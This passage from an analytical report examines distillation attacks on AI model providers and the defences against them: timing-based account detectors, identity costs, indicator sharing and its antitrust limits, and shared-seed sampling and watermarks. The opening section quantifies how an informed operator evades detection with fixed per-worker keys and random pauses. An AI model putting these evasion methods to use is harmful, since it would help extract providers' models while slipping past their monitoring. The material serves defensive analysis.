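Khilar also tested an operator who knows how the timing detectors work. The simulated operator had 40 keys and could choose among several dispatchers, and Khilar added the resulting requests to real traffic from the Chutes platform. Khilar counted a dispatcher as escaping detection if the classifier found no pattern, none of the individual statistics was suspicious, and a search starting from 20% of the keys ranked the others with an AUC below 0.7.

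Giving each worker a fixed key escaped every time. The cost depended on the provider's quotas and the number of workers.

| Workers | Quota per key | Throughput kept, compared with a shared counter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 requests a minute | 98–106% |
| 8 | 3 requests a minute | 55–61% |
| 40 | 3 requests a minute | 83–87% |

In the middle row, the quota limits throughput because eight workers on eight keys can send at most 24 requests a minute, while the other 32 keys go unused. An operator who can run more workers recovers most of the lost throughput, and workers are just software. The loss is therefore substantial only if the provider also limits how much can run at once, or if the accounts have to look like real users. When fixed workers paused between requests as real users do, they kept only 11–15% of the throughput.

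Fixed keys also concentrate the queries. If eight keys carried all 100,000 queries in the first example, each would reach a z of 22 and a content monitor would flag them all. To keep every key's z below 4 without any worker changing keys, the operator would need 250 workers running at once. Anthropic has described a proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts active at once, so some operators can run that many.

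Random pauses protected a shared counter less well. Khilar's classifier still recognised it with pauses of up to 30 seconds, which cut the eight workers' throughput by about half. But the classifier was given the right 40 keys, which a provider would first have to find. Even short pauses lowered the AUC of a search starting from seed accounts from 0.91–0.97 to 0.69. Pauses therefore hinder finding the keys more than recognising their shared timing pattern. Timing analysis remains useful mainly against operators who run unmodified standard software.

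### Transcripts that somebody else collected

When a laboratory buys transcripts, as SenseTime did, the provider may have no extraction campaign to detect. People wrote the prompts because they wanted the answers, a reseller saved the exchanges, and the laboratory never contacted the provider. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, contrasts these purchases with direct attacks, which may be fairly simple to stop. The provider can still look for resellers, but shutting one down doesn't recover the transcripts it has already sold.

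Hiding the reasoning trace makes a purchased transcript less valuable, since a customer who never received the trace can't pass it on, but a provider that protects every trace can still lose something useful through its visible answers. Diao and colleagues trained student models on answers from a large Qwen model with its thinking mode switched off, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 44% to 73% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The visible answers probably included worked steps, so the experiment doesn't show what a student would learn from final answers alone. These students were also small and weak at the task, and a leading laboratory's model would have less to learn from school mathematics.

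### Raising costs and limiting feedback

The splitting formula also shows how much the provider gains by making accounts more expensive. An account can send (4/0.2)² = 400 queries before it reaches the threshold of 4. If an identity that passes the provider's checks costs the operator $20, it adds 5 cents to the cost of each answer. Doubling the monitor's sensitivity would cut the limit to 100 queries and raise the added cost to 20 cents. Lowering the threshold to 2 would do the same but would also flag about 2% of legitimate accounts.

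Identity checks are less effective against stolen keys, whose owners are real, or against a registered company that conceals who controls it, like the one MiniMax set up. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that moderate obstacles will deter anyone. Uren calls the White House's plans for information sharing, coordination and best practices reasonable, but expects Chinese laboratories to commit fully to overcoming them and also argues for stronger controls on chip exports. Such commitment is plausible for a laboratory that has a large budget and wants to build state-of-the-art models, but a smaller company might well give up.

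Charging for blocked requests has a similar limit. At 10 cents each, a trial of 12,000 requests would cost $1,200, which is trivial for a company that trains large models. The charge matters more during the harvest, if most attempts still fail.

A provider can also limit what an operator learns from each trial. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has made it harder to probe Claude's protected reasoning repeatedly through proxy networks. A provider could also delay bans so that the operator can't tell which request caused them, but at Alibaba's peak rate, each hour of delay would let through about 125,000 more exchanges.

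Altered answers give an operator less feedback than a block does, unless the operator's quality checks detect them. The alteration therefore has to harm the student model more than it changes anything the operator can measure, which is hard to do.

### Sharing indicators between providers

If an operator moves to another provider after a ban, a warning from the first provider could help the second stop the campaign sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report published by Hindustan Times. A Czech version, Patria.cz's *OpenAI, Google a Anthropic se spojují proti čínským kopiím svých AI modelů*, adds that the sharing is still limited because the companies are unsure what antitrust rules allow.

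Agreements between competitors draw antitrust scrutiny, and Lawfare argues that even the possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating. Uncertainty about the rules has grown since US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, welcomed the agencies' inquiry into new guidance and asked them to cover AI security. The antitrust risk depends partly on what the companies do together. Sharing a list of stolen cards looks like ordinary fraud prevention, but an agreement that all three will refuse the same customer is much closer to a boycott.

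In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A one-page summary from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) describes it as a targeted affirmative defence for companies that collaborate in good faith on specified AI security risks. These companies could still be sued, but they would win by showing that they had met the Act's conditions. According to PRIA's summary of the Act, the conditions include written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division and limits on how companies use the information. Courts could also stop conduct that harms competition.

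Schnabel and Crane argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) that the bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Schnabel also endorsed the bill in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). There is a good case for some protection, because companies that each see only part of a campaign have reason to share what they find. But the same companies would gain commercially from excluding Chinese rivals and hindering resellers who undercut their prices. A narrow defence with notice and court supervision therefore seems safer than a general exemption.

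Sharing lists of flagged accounts can also spread mistakes. Suppose a provider circulates a list of 1,178 accounts, of which only 180 belong to a campaign. If the provider blocks them all and three competitors automatically do the same, 998 innocent customers could lose access to all four companies' models and might not find out which company made the error. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing only confirmed cases and by investigating accounts that other companies report before deciding whether to ban them.

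Prompts are the riskiest evidence for providers to share with competitors. Anthropic found names, e-mail addresses, company data and working passwords in the requests that Chinese laboratories relayed or replayed from their own users, and sharing those prompts would expose the same people again. Coded fingerprints of cards and prompt templates reveal less, but a competitor that already has a matching card or template would still learn that the provider had seen it.

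### Defences that work without linking accounts

Some defences change what an operator can learn from the answers, so the provider doesn't have to identify the accounts first. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, by Diao and colleagues, does this by controlling the randomness in how a model generates answers. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and picks one at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Normally every answer gets an unrelated seed. The method instead sorts queries into buckets by meaning and counts each account's queries in each bucket. A secret function turns the bucket and the count into the seed.

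If one account asks ten versions of the same problem, its count rises from 1 to 10, so it gets ten different seeds and its answers vary as usual. Ten accounts that ask one version each all get the same seed, because each has a count of 1, and their answers tend to be alike. An operator who spreads similar questions over many accounts therefore collects repetitive material, although the answer probabilities for each individual account are unchanged.

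With shared seeds, Diao and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the student's loss on harvested answers and its loss on new ones. The bound shrinks as 1/√(NT) instead of 1/√(KT), where K is the number of accounts, T is the number of queries per account, and N is the number of buckets the campaign uses. It also includes error terms that depend on how well the buckets group similar questions. For 1,000 accounts and 50 buckets, the sample-size term is √(1,000/50), or about 4.5, times as large as it would be without shared seeds. Sharing seeds has little or no benefit if the campaign covers as many buckets as it has accounts.

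In the language experiments, the teacher answered ten versions of each problem, and versions in the same bucket shared a seed 70% of the time. The table gives each student's accuracy.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary answers | Answers with shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH, a harder set of problems | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
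| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval, a programming test | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students lost about 19% to 44% of their gain from distillation, so most of the benefit remained. That would still be a worthwhile reduction for a defence that doesn't lower the quality of anyone's answers. The effect also depends on strong coupling. In a separate test with images, setting both the shared part of the randomness and the accuracy of the buckets to 0.7 worsened a standard image-quality score only from 8.5 to 9.2 (lower is better), while setting both to 1.0 worsened it to 29.8.

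The experiment also favoured the defence, because every problem appeared ten times in different words. An operator who divides a long list of different problems among the accounts would send fewer similar questions for the shared seeds to affect. Diao and colleagues accept that an operator might also work out the buckets and arrange queries around them, and they offer no guarantee against this. Nobody has tested the method on long programming sessions like those Alibaba collected, where near-identical conversations are rare.

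A watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in a model's choice of words. Diao and colleagues cite research showing that a student model trained on watermarked text can carry detectable traces of the pattern, even when only a small part of its training data was watermarked. A watermark would stay in a purchased transcript, which gives it an advantage over every detector that examines accounts. However, it doesn't prevent distillation, and most schemes slightly change the answers that all customers receive. Finding the pattern in a student model also wouldn't show who collected the text or whether the laboratory knew its source.

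Shared seeds also affect honest users. Each account's answers look normal on their own, but two students who ask the same question for the first time could receive the same essay. Researchers who use many accounts to measure how much a model's answers vary would underestimate the variation. Diao and colleagues suggest giving such researchers a separate route with ordinary sampling, but the provider would have to decide who qualifies, and a distiller could apply too.
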